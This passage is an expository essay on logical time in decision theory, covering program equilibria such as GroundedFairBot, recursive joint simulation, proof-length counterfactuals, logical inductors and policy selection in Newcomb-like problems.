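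Lewis and Richardson find no reason to accept the premise, and they count the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it, but they do not prove it false in general. Counting steps proves it false for simulators, though not for a predictor who knows a theorem about the avoider and can finish in fewer steps than the avoider takes. The order cannot loop among simulators, because at most one of two agents can run the other to the end. The same limit applies to an agent in Newcomb's problem who tries to simulate her predictor.

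### Two programs that run each other

The shortage of time has nothing to do with hostility. It also arises between players who would both be glad to agree. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
Mirror(opponent):
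    return opponent(Mirror)
```

Mirror does well against a program that doesn't simulate. If the opponent always cooperates, Mirror runs it, gets "cooperate" and does the same. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who knows she faces Mirror can get $1,000,000 with a program that always cooperates and only $1,000 with one that always defects. But if both players submit Mirror, the call Mirror(Mirror) starts by making the same call again, and so on forever, so no call ever returns.

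The two programs' definitions are compatible. If both programs cooperated, both definitions would be satisfied, and the same is true if both defected. Each of these outcomes is a consistent answer, but running the programs produces neither.

The computer scientist Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with a single random choice. With a small probability ε (epsilon), his program cooperates without looking at its opponent:

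```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

If ε is 0.05 and two of these programs meet, the first run has a 5% chance of stopping at once. Otherwise it runs the opponent, which has the same 5% chance of stopping and otherwise runs the first program again, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 runs and 0.6% after 100. This chance approaches zero, so the chain ends with probability 1, although no fixed number of runs is sure to be enough. The average length is 1/ε, or 20 runs, of which 19 are simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, up to the real one. The other player's real program starts its own chain, which also ends in cooperation.

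Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. If an opponent's program cooperates with probability q, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and the opponent's expected payoff is $51,000 + $949,000q, which is highest when q is 1. Two copies of GroundedFairBot are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also reports. An older program, which several authors had proposed since the 1980s, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies of it are also in equilibrium, and it needs no simulation, but it defects if the opponent's code has even one extra space.

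The random stop removes the loop because each call makes its own random draw. Calls at different depths are therefore different computations, just as computing the factorial of 5 is a different computation from computing the factorial of 4. Each call depends only on the one below it, and the deepest depends on none. The calls form a finite sequence, with the deepest simulation earliest and the real program last.

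A loop remains if we describe the programs by their probabilities instead of by single runs. Let a and b be the chances that the two programs cooperate. Then a = 0.05 + 0.95b and b = 0.05 + 0.95a, so each depends on the other. The only solution is a = b = 1. For two copies of Mirror, the equations would reduce to a = b, which has a solution for every probability. The random draw therefore stops the chain and also leaves only one consistent answer. If each program defected whenever it didn't simulate the other, the only solution would be a = b = 0. The outcome is thus set by the move the programmer chose for runs without a simulation, and the simulations only copy that move.

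### What the simulator pays, and what she misses

A small ε makes the chain long, but a large one makes the program easier to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, GroundedFairBot with ε = 0.05 cooperates 5% of the time and gets nothing for it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects to the potentially long running times. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) finds the long exchange of calls a little wasteful and recalls a tournament for such programs that disqualified any entry that ran too long.

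In this interview, Oesterheld agrees about the waste and suggests a shortcut. A clever compiler could detect that two such programs only call each other until one of them stops. It could then draw the depth of the chain at random and use the fact that copying "cooperate" any number of times still gives "cooperate". Neither program would have to run the other, and each would compute its opponent's move in fewer steps than the simulation takes, so even here the extra steps are not essential.

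Simulating an opponent also shows only what it does, not what its choice depends on. GroundedFairBot cooperates with anything that always cooperates, which in Oesterheld's example could be a rock with "cooperate" written on it. A player could defect against the rock and get $1,001,000. But GroundedFairBot can't distinguish the rock from a program that copies its opponent, because both return "cooperate". It could run the opponent a second time against a program that defects, though Filan points out that two simulations at every level grow into a large tree.

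Oesterheld is not sure that cooperating with the rock is a mistake. The opponent's author may have chosen at random from a list of programs in which the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first loses the cooperation of the second. So before a player exploits a rock, she has to ask whether anybody is simulating what she does to rocks. Filan replies that her surroundings contain far more inanimate objects than agents, and that treating them all as possible tests could lead to bad decisions. They disagree about what a player should believe about who wrote the program she faces. Oesterheld's caution is reasonable in a game where every player knows the literature on such programs, but there's little reason to extend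 it to everyday objects such as water bottles.

### Single games as repeated games

As Oesterheld points out, GroundedFairBot resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. GroundedFairBot cooperates at the random stop, which corresponds to the first round, and otherwise copies the opponent's move in its simulation, which corresponds to the previous round.

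Demski claims more broadly that in logical time all games are iterated games. An agent tries to forecast what will happen in her situation by comparing it with similar problems that are small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Once she has looked at those games, she is later than they are and can treat them as earlier rounds. Two agents who reason this way can play tit-for-tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where each cooperates if the version of her opponent that had less time to think cooperated.

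It is less clear why agents should copy their opponents. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who defects today may lose her opponent's cooperation tomorrow, but a game played once has no later rounds. Copying the opponent benefits an agent only if her own choice may serve as an earlier round for somebody who thinks longer. An agent who is certain that nobody comes after her in logical time has no such reason to cooperate. She needs to be unsure whether she is last, or to follow a policy she would have chosen while still unsure.

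A commenter on Demski's post asked whether agents could instead learn to play the single game through repetition, with no memory of individual rounds. That would rule out tit-for-tat, which depends on remembering the last move. Demski answered that an agent who learns anything carries something over from earlier games, and that an opponent can exploit this. In chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a learner could discover that going straight teaches the other driver to swerve. Another commenter thought the proposal was closer to real reasoning than Demski allowed, since an agent might work out an opponent's exact behaviour but refuse to look at certain parts of it. The result would be a jumble of partly remembered games instead of an orderly series of rounds.

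If single games do behave like repeated ones, they also inherit the problem that many outcomes can be stable, including poor ones. The folk theorem of game theory applies to games that go on indefinitely, or that always have a high enough chance of continuing for another round. In these games, players can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, using strategies that give none of them a reason to deviate, provided that each player gets more than the minimum to which the others could hold her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with our payoffs, that minimum is $1,000. Two players could therefore cooperate in one round out of ten and defect in the other nine, with the threat that any departure ends all cooperation. Each would get an average of about $100,900 a round, roughly a tenth of what full cooperation pays, and neither could do better by deviating alone.

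Demski attributes this to the difficulty of separating learning from teaching. Tit-for-tat responds to what the opponent has done and also gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, and nobody has a general account of how to do both at once. Repeating the repeated game doesn't solve the problem, because the result is only a longer repeated game. So Demski's claim, if correct, shows that cooperation is possible in a single game, but not that rational agents would reach it.

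### Simulating the whole game together

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) turned the comparison with repeated games into a theorem in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Two artificial agents are about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a device first shows both of them a simulation of their game. Suppose the simulated agents have no such device. The real agents then know that they are real, because they have just watched a simulation, and that nobody will react to what they do. They therefore defect, even if the simulated agents cooperated.

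Now suppose the simulated agents have a device too, and so do the agents they watch. To prevent an endless regress, the device rejects each request with a small probability, say 1%. Every agent sees all the simulations below her before she acts, but she doesn't know how many levels lie above. One stable strategy is to cooperate unless some simulation below shows a defection. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting would earn her an extra $1,000. She has a 99% chance of being in a simulation, in which case her defection would lead to defection at every level above and cost her real counterpart $999,000. On average, defecting would gain $10 and lose $989,010.

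The theorem assumes that the device runs a further simulation with the same probability p at every level, that the agents cannot tell a simulation from reality, and that only the real agents' actions earn payoffs, which are all that any of the agents care about. Under these conditions, the game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts for p times as much as the one before, meaning that any given strategies yield the same expected payoffs in both games.

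To prove this, Kovarik and colleagues match the deepest simulation to the first round and the real game to the last. The chance that exactly k simulations precede the real game is pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight of round k + 1 in the repeated game. The two games match only in their average payoffs, because the repeated game adds up payoffs from many rounds, whereas a single round determines the payoff in the recursive game. But equal averages are enough for the folk theorem to apply to the recursive game too, including the unfair outcomes. For example, one player could insist that the other let herself be exploited whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten.

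This confirms Demski's claim for agents who share such a device. In most games nobody supplies the earlier rounds, so an agent who only thinks about her opponent has to imagine them herself, and her opponent may be imagining different ones. The theorem also doesn't support logical causality, because the real agents watch the simulated moves on a screen, and those moves affect them by ordinary causes. Kovarik and colleagues point out that their result doesn't depend on whether one should take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

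The assumption that agents cannot detect a simulation is sometimes easy to satisfy. Two donors could each submit a program to a trusted third party, who would run the nested simulations and pay out whatever the top-level programs decided. But if the agents had to send the money from real bank accounts, the simulations would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

A known limit on the number of simulations does more damage to cooperation. Suppose the device attempts each further simulation with a probability of 80% but never runs more than three. This is equivalent to a four-round game whose rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. An agent who sees three simulations below her knows that she is real, so she defects. An agent who sees two then has no later cooperation to protect, so she defects too, and the same reasoning applies down to the deepest simulation. Some other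 games allow cooperation even over a known number of rounds, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation requires that no agent can be sure she is last. Since every real computer can run only a limited number of simulations, the agents must at least be uncertain where the limit lies.

### More than two players

GroundedFairBot may never halt with three players, because each program has two opponents to run. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 others on average, and the chance that the process ever ends is about 5%. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this a "hydra of simulations". A program could run just one opponent, chosen at random, but then it may be unable to identify whom to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may have been punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper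 simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one smaller than ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, for each earlier round. For these runs, it removes some of the first numbers from the sequence, which makes the counts smaller. No chain of calls can be longer than the original count, so the process ends. Each program also receives the whole history of play, whereas GroundedFairBot receives only its opponent's last move. With these programs, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players.

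The shared numbers work as a common clock. When each program has to draw its own numbers, the programs have no common count of rounds, and Cooper and colleagues show that simulation can then sustain fewer outcomes. Some outcomes are stable for programs that compare each other's code but cannot be reached by any program that works by simulation. Exactly which outcomes simulation can still sustain is an open question. This partly answers the commenter who wondered when agents would have an incentive to measure logical time in compatible ways, because a common measure makes more agreements stable, though some of them are bad.

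## Can proof length or computing time define the order?

The shared random numbers worked as a clock only for programs that received them. A clock for computations in general would need to use something that every computation has. Every computation has a running time, but programs that compute the same answer can take different times. Using the quickest program's time doesn't solve this, because the quickest way to return a given number is to print it, and some functions have no quickest program, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967. Proofs are more promising, because a proof from fixed axioms has to establish that the answer is right.

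### Dating a statement by its shortest proof

In the first of Demski's toy models, a theorem prover lists the theorems of a formal system in order of the length of their shortest proofs. A statement's date in logical time is its place in this list. "This program returns 5" comes late if its only proof is a record of a long run, and early if a few lines of reasoning are enough to prove it. The statement giving the sum of the first billion odd numbers comes early, because the formula n² provides a short proof.

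Because each date is a number, this order cannot loop. But it also ranks unrelated theorems if one proof is a few symbols shorter than the other. An earlier date is therefore not enough for one theorem to influence another, though it might be necessary.

The dates suggest a way to suppose something impossible, such as that a theorem is false. We hold fixed only what has a much earlier date than the theorem, let the rest vary, and consider only consequences that follow much sooner than the contradiction does. Holding fixed everything earlier would always fail, because the last step of the theorem's shortest proof derives it from lines with shorter proofs, and those lines together contradict the supposition at once. Even the restricted rule leaves almost nothing to consider for "7 does not divide 1331", because the whole proof takes a line or two. It works better for Fermat's last theorem,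 whose known proof is very long, so somebody who supposes the theorem false can reason for many pages before reaching a contradiction.

### The short-proof conjecture

Garrabrant conjectured at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. When φ is false, both implications are true, because a false statement implies everything. But the proof of the first may go straight from φ to ψ, while the proof of the second has to go through a long disproof of φ.

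Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem faces a perfect predictor and takes one box after a long deliberation. "If she takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty" follows in a few lines from how the predictor works. Proving "if she takes both boxes, the opaque box is full" requires working through her deliberation to find that she doesn't take both. The first statement has the shorter proof, so the conjecture selects it, as a one-boxer would want.

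Garrabrant left "much shorter" vague on purpose and fixed no particular proof system. He also offered only a sufficient condition for a good counterfactual, not a definition. The participants expected to refute the conjecture quickly, and their first attempts failed. Sam Eisenstat then found a counterexample, which he simplified in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It uses Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and two short programs:

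```
World():
    if Agent() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

Agent():
    if PA proves "if Agent() = 1, then World() = 10":
        return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

The world pays 10 for choosing 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and it pays 5 for choosing 2. The agent chooses 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. Yet PA proves that choosing 1 pays 0, roughly as follows. Suppose the agent chooses 1. By its code, PA then proves that choosing 1 pays 10. That proof can be checked inside PA, so PA also proves that the agent chooses 1, and hence that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

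PA does not prove the opposite, that choosing 1 gives something other than 0, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would find its proof, choose 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent chose 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. This seems wrong, because PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, and if it is, the code gives 10 for choosing 1. The agent in fact chooses 2 and gets 5.

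Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols, which answers the possible objection that the comparison is unfair when one of the two proofs does not exist. The argument that choosing 1 brings 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that choosing 1 brings 10. The proof traces the agent's computation to show that it chooses 2, so "it chooses 1" is false and implies anything. This proof must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would have found it and chosen 1.

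Eisenstat traces the fault to the step from "the agent chooses 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the choice, so this step reasons from an effect back to its cause. This is valid logic, but the effects of surgery on a causal graph spread only forwards along the arrows, and a proof has no arrows. Proof length therefore measures how easily one statement leads to another, but not whether the reasoning went forwards or backwards.

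Here PA proves a connection between the agent's choice and the consistency of arithmetic, which nobody expected. A defender could say that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, and that PA cannot prove its own consistency. That would explain PA proving nothing about the payoff, which is not what happens here.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by comparing proofs from premises that include the supposition. If d(ψ) is the length of the shortest proof of ψ from these premises, the value of ψ is

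d(not ψ) / (d(ψ) + d(not ψ)).

A statement with a ten-line proof and a ninety-line disproof gets 0.9. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are that PA is consistent and that the agent chooses 1. These premises contradict each other, but "the payoff is 10" follows from them immediately, whereas deriving "the payoff is 0" requires the incompleteness theorem. "The payoff is 10" therefore gets a value close to 1, as it should.

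This gives the right answer only because somebody added the consistency of PA to the premises, which amounts to deciding in advance what the agent's choice cannot affect. The values are also not very informative when the premises contradict each other quickly. If a contradiction takes 20 lines, every statement has a proof of about 21 lines, so no value can rise above about 0.95. Yet mathematicians reasoned sensibly in naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in it. The post now opens with a notice that the revived conjecture also fails, because of another counterexample from Eisenstat.

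### Stronger axioms, shorter proofs

A date based on proof length depends on the axioms, which is a defect even if the date is used only as a requirement for influence. Gödel showed in 1936 that a stronger system can have drastically shorter proofs of statements that a weaker system also proves. One example is the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If PA had such a short proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists, which would contradict the sentence. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. Anyone who adds the consistency of PA as an axiom can write this argument out as a proof of reasonable length. PA alone can prove the sentence only by something like checking every string of fewer than a googolplex of symbols.

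For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length n in the stronger system but none shorter than f(n) in the weaker one. So no computable rule can convert dates in the stronger system into dates in the weaker one.

Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, written PA + Con(PA). She searches for proofs of up to 10,000 symbols that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box if she finds one. The agent reasons in PA alone, where the shortest proof of what the agent will do has a million symbols. The agent can work out the prediction by going through the predictor's short search, so the prediction comes first in the agent's ordering. But whether the search succeeds depends on what the agent's program does, so the prediction also depends on a computation that comes much later in that ordering.

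The agent cannot prove this dependence from her own axioms. She would have to rule out the predictor proving "she takes one box" about an agent who takes two, which requires trusting PA + Con(PA). PA cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that of a stronger system. She could check the predictor's limited search by running all of it, but she would then know the prediction before deciding. The prediction therefore looks to her like an early fact that she cannot control. Demski notes that we, who trust the stronger axioms, can see that agents would do better by acting as though they controlled it.

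He describes the situation as two-dimensional logical time. One dimension is the length of the proofs an agent can use, and the other is the strength of her axioms. He imagines an agent with an oracle that gives her access to arbitrarily long proofs. She is later in proof length, and the predictor is later in axiom strength. If being later required being at least as late in both dimensions, neither would come after the other, like two space-like separated events. That is also wrong, since each can depend on the other. A pair of dates therefore avoids a loop in the numbers only by leaving out influence that the order was supposed to record.

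### A market in mathematical statements

Demski thinks that the two dimensions merge in logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to show that the laws suit only a reasoner who has already done every computation. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that standard theories of choice also assume such a reasoner.

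*Logical Induction* solves this with a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the probability the reasoner gives the statement that day. A separate deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that has a PA proof of at most n characters. Proof length therefore sets a theorem's date, the day it first appears on the list, as in Demski's first model. The market adds beliefs about statements whose date has not yet arrived.

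Traders are programs that read the history of prices and place orders. A trader's running time on day n is at most polynomial in n, so it can run for longer each day, but not exponentially longer. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell a share each day and pay out $1 about one day in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. No trader can do this forever, so the price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Similarly, if a program can return 0 or 1 but not both, the prices of "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" come to total no more than $1, even if the program is far too slow to run.

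The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues keep this loop from causing a problem by requiring that orders change continuously with prices, so that there is always some price at which a trader would neither buy nor sell. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists by building one, which combines more and more traders as the days pass. They describe it as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how soon the prices become good.

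### Do stronger axioms amount to more time?

A logical inductor can learn what stronger axioms imply without adopting them. A trader could look each day for short proofs in PA + Con(PA) about the outputs of slow programs and buy shares in whatever it finds proofs for. If the programs keep returning what the proofs predict, the trader would profit from any price well below $1, so the price has to rise. Market prices then match the stronger system's predictions because its earlier predictions were correct, long before PA proves the same results. Given enough days, an inductor based on weak axioms forecasts about as well as someone with strong ones, which is why Demski says that computing time and logical strength are "more or less the same".

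*Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* proves a related result, that running the market for longer makes it resistant to traders with more computing power. The prices of an ordinary logical inductor on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth entry is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, form a logical inductor against traders that may use exponential time. If an exponential-time trader could exploit these prices, an ordinary trader could wait for those days and copy its orders, because by then the day number is so large that the exponential computation fits within a polynomial limit.

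The merger is incomplete for statements that PA never settles. An inductor over PA cannot become certain of a statement that has neither a proof nor a disproof, so its price for "PA is consistent" stays below $1 forever, while PA + Con(PA) has that statement as an axiom. But PA eventually settles the output of every program that finishes, and logical time is meant to order these computations.

Computing time in this sense is a better scale than proof length, but it still needs to be paired with counterfactuals. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible suppositions. A mathematician who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false may say that non-modular elliptic curves would exist, rather than that everything would follow. They consider it unclear how well their inductors do here. According to *Towards a Formalisation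 of Logical Counterfactuals*, an inductor that has run for only a short time often gives intuitively correct answers. The paper suggests that the supposition may lie closer to its consequence than to the axioms that refute it, so the inductor finds the connection before the contradiction. *Counterfactual Induction* builds a variant of the market whose prices follow proof length even in impossible worlds, which requires a more general notion than probability. Neither approach removes Eisenstat's difficulty, since a short proof can still run from effect to cause.

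Agents that choose by comparing a market's expected payoffs conditional on each act face a further problem, because a bet conditional on an act becomes void if the agent doesn't perform it. A rich trader could bet that taking a $10 note would bring nothing and that taking a $5 note would bring $5. The agent would then take the $5 every time, and the trader would never lose money on its false claim about the $10. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes giving the traders a possible act as an input and rewarding them for their predictions about the acts that agents really took. He thinks his scheme probably suffers from such false counterfactuals too. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each act regardless of its expected payoff.

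### Agents who learn each other's habits

Demski says that a single scale of computing time does not rule out mutual prediction, even though the agent who thinks for longer always comes later on that scale. If an agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern of decisions in some situation, a fairly young inductor can learn the pattern from similar agents in smaller problems and use it to forecast agents who use far more computing power. The older agent can meanwhile simulate the young inductor and read its forecast, so each predicts the other well.

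According to Demski, such agents more or less reach a correlated equilibrium when they play games against each other. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee picks a combination of moves at random and tells each player only her own move, and no player can gain by disobeying. For example, two drivers in a game of chicken could let a coin decide who goes straight. The driver told to swerve would crash if she disobeyed, and the driver told to go straight has no reason to swerve, because she expects the other to do so. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round, since players in a Nash equilibrium randomise separately.

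*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives the argument and sketches how two inductors could do without the referee. A trader in the first market pushes down the expected payoff of swerving on even days, and a trader in the second market does the same on odd days. Each agent learns which days the other goes straight, and swerves on those days. This pattern can persist after the traders have run out of money, because an agent that experiments with going straight on a day when it usually swerves will crash. The resulting frequencies match none of the three Nash equilibria of the game played once.

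Players can learn to play in this way without a loop. The proof adapts an older one about players who respond to their opponents' past moves. Even quite simple players can learn this. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that play leads to correlated equilibrium if each player switches moves with a probability proportional to her regret at not having played differently before. In every such process, today's move depends on earlier days, which for the inductors are smaller versions of the same problem.

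However, the inductor result requires that, in the limit, a player's probabilities for her opponent's move stay the same whichever move she supposes she makes. This strong condition holds if the players are too similar in strength to predict each other's exact moves. A commenter asked whether anyone could prove it in a non-trivial case, such as two identical players. The condition also rules out the dependence that matters in Newcomb's problem, where supposing a different choice changes the probability that the box is full. Demski adds that these agents consider only the payoff of the current decision and ignore the fact that the games they learn from are repeated, which leaves them worse off even in that one decision.

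### Must an early forecast be less accurate?

Demski's argument that lost accuracy breaks the loop fails for the sum of odd numbers. Whether it works in other cases depends on where the early forecast comes from.

If the forecast is proved from stronger axioms, the risk is that those axioms are inconsistent. When the agent's program finishes, PA proves what it returned. PA + Con(PA) contains PA, so if it proved a different output, it would be inconsistent. So if the stronger system is consistent, its proofs about finished computations are never wrong, and the agent's deliberation adds nothing to them. If it is inconsistent, it proves everything and its forecasts are worthless. The risk therefore reflects our doubt about the axioms rather than a small contribution the agent makes each time, and it doesn't separate the forecast from the choice.

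The argument is stronger when the predictor forecasts from a pattern in earlier cases and can find no short proof of the agent's choice. The forecast then depends on those cases, while the decision depends on them and on whatever else the agent works out. The earlier cases come first, then the forecast, then the decision, so the order does not loop. This holds however small the forecast's error is, provided the predictor has not computed this particular decision.

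The agent can still add less and less to the forecast over time. Suppose a young inductor's forecast is wrong only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 20 in the first million days. On almost every day, the late agent does exactly what the young inductor forecast. As the error rate falls, the reason to worry about a loop gets stronger. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs with probability δ, an agent who counts the forecast as dependent on her choice expects $999,000 − $2,000,000δ more from taking one box than from taking both. The difference is $979,000 with an error rate of 1%, and $998,998 with an error rate of one in a million. The small error puts the forecast before the decision, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should treat the forecast as settled.

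A game from the argument for correlated equilibria shows the effect on payoffs. Each day, an agent and a much stronger opponent each show one side of a coin. The agent wins, say, $1 if the sides differ, one cent if both are heads, and nothing if both are tails, while the opponent wants the sides to match. In the only Nash equilibrium, each side comes up about half the time and the agent makes about 50 cents a day. But the opponent can simulate which side the agent will prefer, and fails to foresee only when the agent will explore. If exploration becomes ever rarer, the agent can almost never surprise the opponent, so it does best to show heads and collect its cent. The agent has learned that the opponent will match it, the opponent has computed what the agent will do, and each is wrong on a share of days that tends to zero. Yet play settles on an outcome that is neither a Nash nor a correlated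 equilibrium.

### Early prices and short proof searches

Even if running a market for longer is like searching for longer proofs, a young market differs from a short proof search in an important way, according to the discussion of *Predictable Exploration*. The post proposes that an agent use a young market to choose a policy and an older one to carry it out. This depends on the young market making sound choices about a predictor who may use stronger axioms. The market can do so because it can learn from a record that the predictor is usually right, whereas an agent who relies on proofs has no such way to trust axioms stronger than her own.

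The discussion tests this on the predictor who searches PA + Con(PA) for a proof that the agent takes one box. In this example, the predictor has a million steps and the agent, who reasons in PA, has a billion. If the agent could stop after a thousand steps, and those were enough to find some interesting proofs, she could argue that taking one box now would leave a short proof for the predictor to find. She would then get the million dollars without needing to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound. It is difficult to build an agent who stops early here but thinks longer in problems where that helps.

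To choose when to stop, she would need a moment early enough for her to prove that the predictor could still find a proof of her choice if she acted at once. The moment must also be late enough for her to have checked that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time available, since otherwise she might hope to take both boxes and find both full. According to the discussion, it is very unlikely that any length of proof meets both conditions, because a bounded form of Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

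The requirement for a market is weaker, because its prices only have to make the predictor's reliability very probable, and they can do so before anyone can verify it. According to the discussion, a logical inductor therefore quite likely has a window in which it has run long enough to trust the predictor, but not so long that the predictor can't foresee its choice. This is a plausible conjecture, but an agent cannot use guarantees that hold only in the limit to work out on which day the window opens or whether it has already closed.

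## When does it pay to be earlier, and when later?

Newcomb's problem usually gives the predictor more computing power than the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an example of Drescher's, the agent has more. The earliest write-up listed in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* is from 2011, by the user cousin_it. If the limits are the same as in the proof-search example, a million steps for the predictor and a billion for the agent, and each has the other's code, the agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn what the opaque box holds before she chooses. The predictor can't run the agent but can reason about her code.

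Suppose the agent computes the forecast first and then takes whatever pays most. Whichever forecast she finds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor sees this from a few lines of the agent's code, forecasts "two boxes" and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent works out that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Another agent has the same computing power but takes one box regardless of the forecast. She is just as easy to predict, and she gets $1,000,000.

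The agent and the predictor depend on each other. The agent runs the predictor's program and uses the forecast, and the predictor would have made a different forecast if the agent's code were different. But the forecast depends only on the agent's policy, the rule for what she does after each forecast, whereas her act depends on both the policy and the forecast. If she fixes the policy before she runs the predictor, the order is policy, forecast, act, and it does not loop. The problem then amounts to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The order does loop if she uses the forecast to choose the policy.

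*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* studies the problem using agents who search for proofs. The agent's axioms prove that taking one box yields $0, but not that it yields $1,000,000. A commenter points out that the agent doesn't know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so she is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that her axioms prove only the payoff that discourages her from taking one box, since one might expect them to prove both payoffs or neither when she doesn't take one box.

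Practice might teach an agent to decide early. She could start by working on smaller versions of the problem and notice that agents who settled on one box early got the million. Or she could learn over many rounds that the box is full whenever she takes one box without running a compute-heavy program. Neither method is sure to work. She may notice the pattern only after she has computed the forecast. And if she knows which round is the last, the reason for taking one box unravels backward from that round, as cooperation did among agents who knew the limit on simulations.

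### Letting an early stage choose the policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that chooses a policy, then forecasts, then acts, with the work divided between a young market and an older one as already described. The market, a logical inductor, first runs for f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Its prices then give an expected payoff for each policy on a list, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest. The market continues to day n, and the policy determines the act from that day's prices. If f(n) were the square root of n, an agent that thinks for 10,000 days would choose its policy using the prices from day 100. The agent also explores other policies occasionally.

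A policy can be any program, but the interesting ones tend to be short and leave most of the computation to the late market. For example, the policy "take the act with the highest expected payoff" only compares a few prices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy might read the probability that the other player cooperates, and cooperate with a slightly higher probability.

Suppose the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor can run a market for 1,000 days. That is enough to reproduce the 100-day market's choice of policy, but not the agent's 10,000 days of thought. On day 100 the market cannot yet determine the forecast, but it assigns a high probability to a full box if the policy is to take one box. It therefore selects that policy, and the predictor fills the box. After 10,000 days the agent can work out that both boxes are full, but she still follows the policy and takes only one.

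The best policy depends on what the predictor rewards. If she fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and average nearly $1,000,050. If she instead puts in an amount proportional to her confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent does best by taking one box every time.

Success depends on f picking an early stage at which the market already trusts the predictor and the predictor can still foresee the choice made then. Against a predictor who can run the market for only 50 days, day 100 is too late. Demski gives no rule for finding the right stage. A slower-growing f covers more problems, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies, which he regards as a real trade-off.

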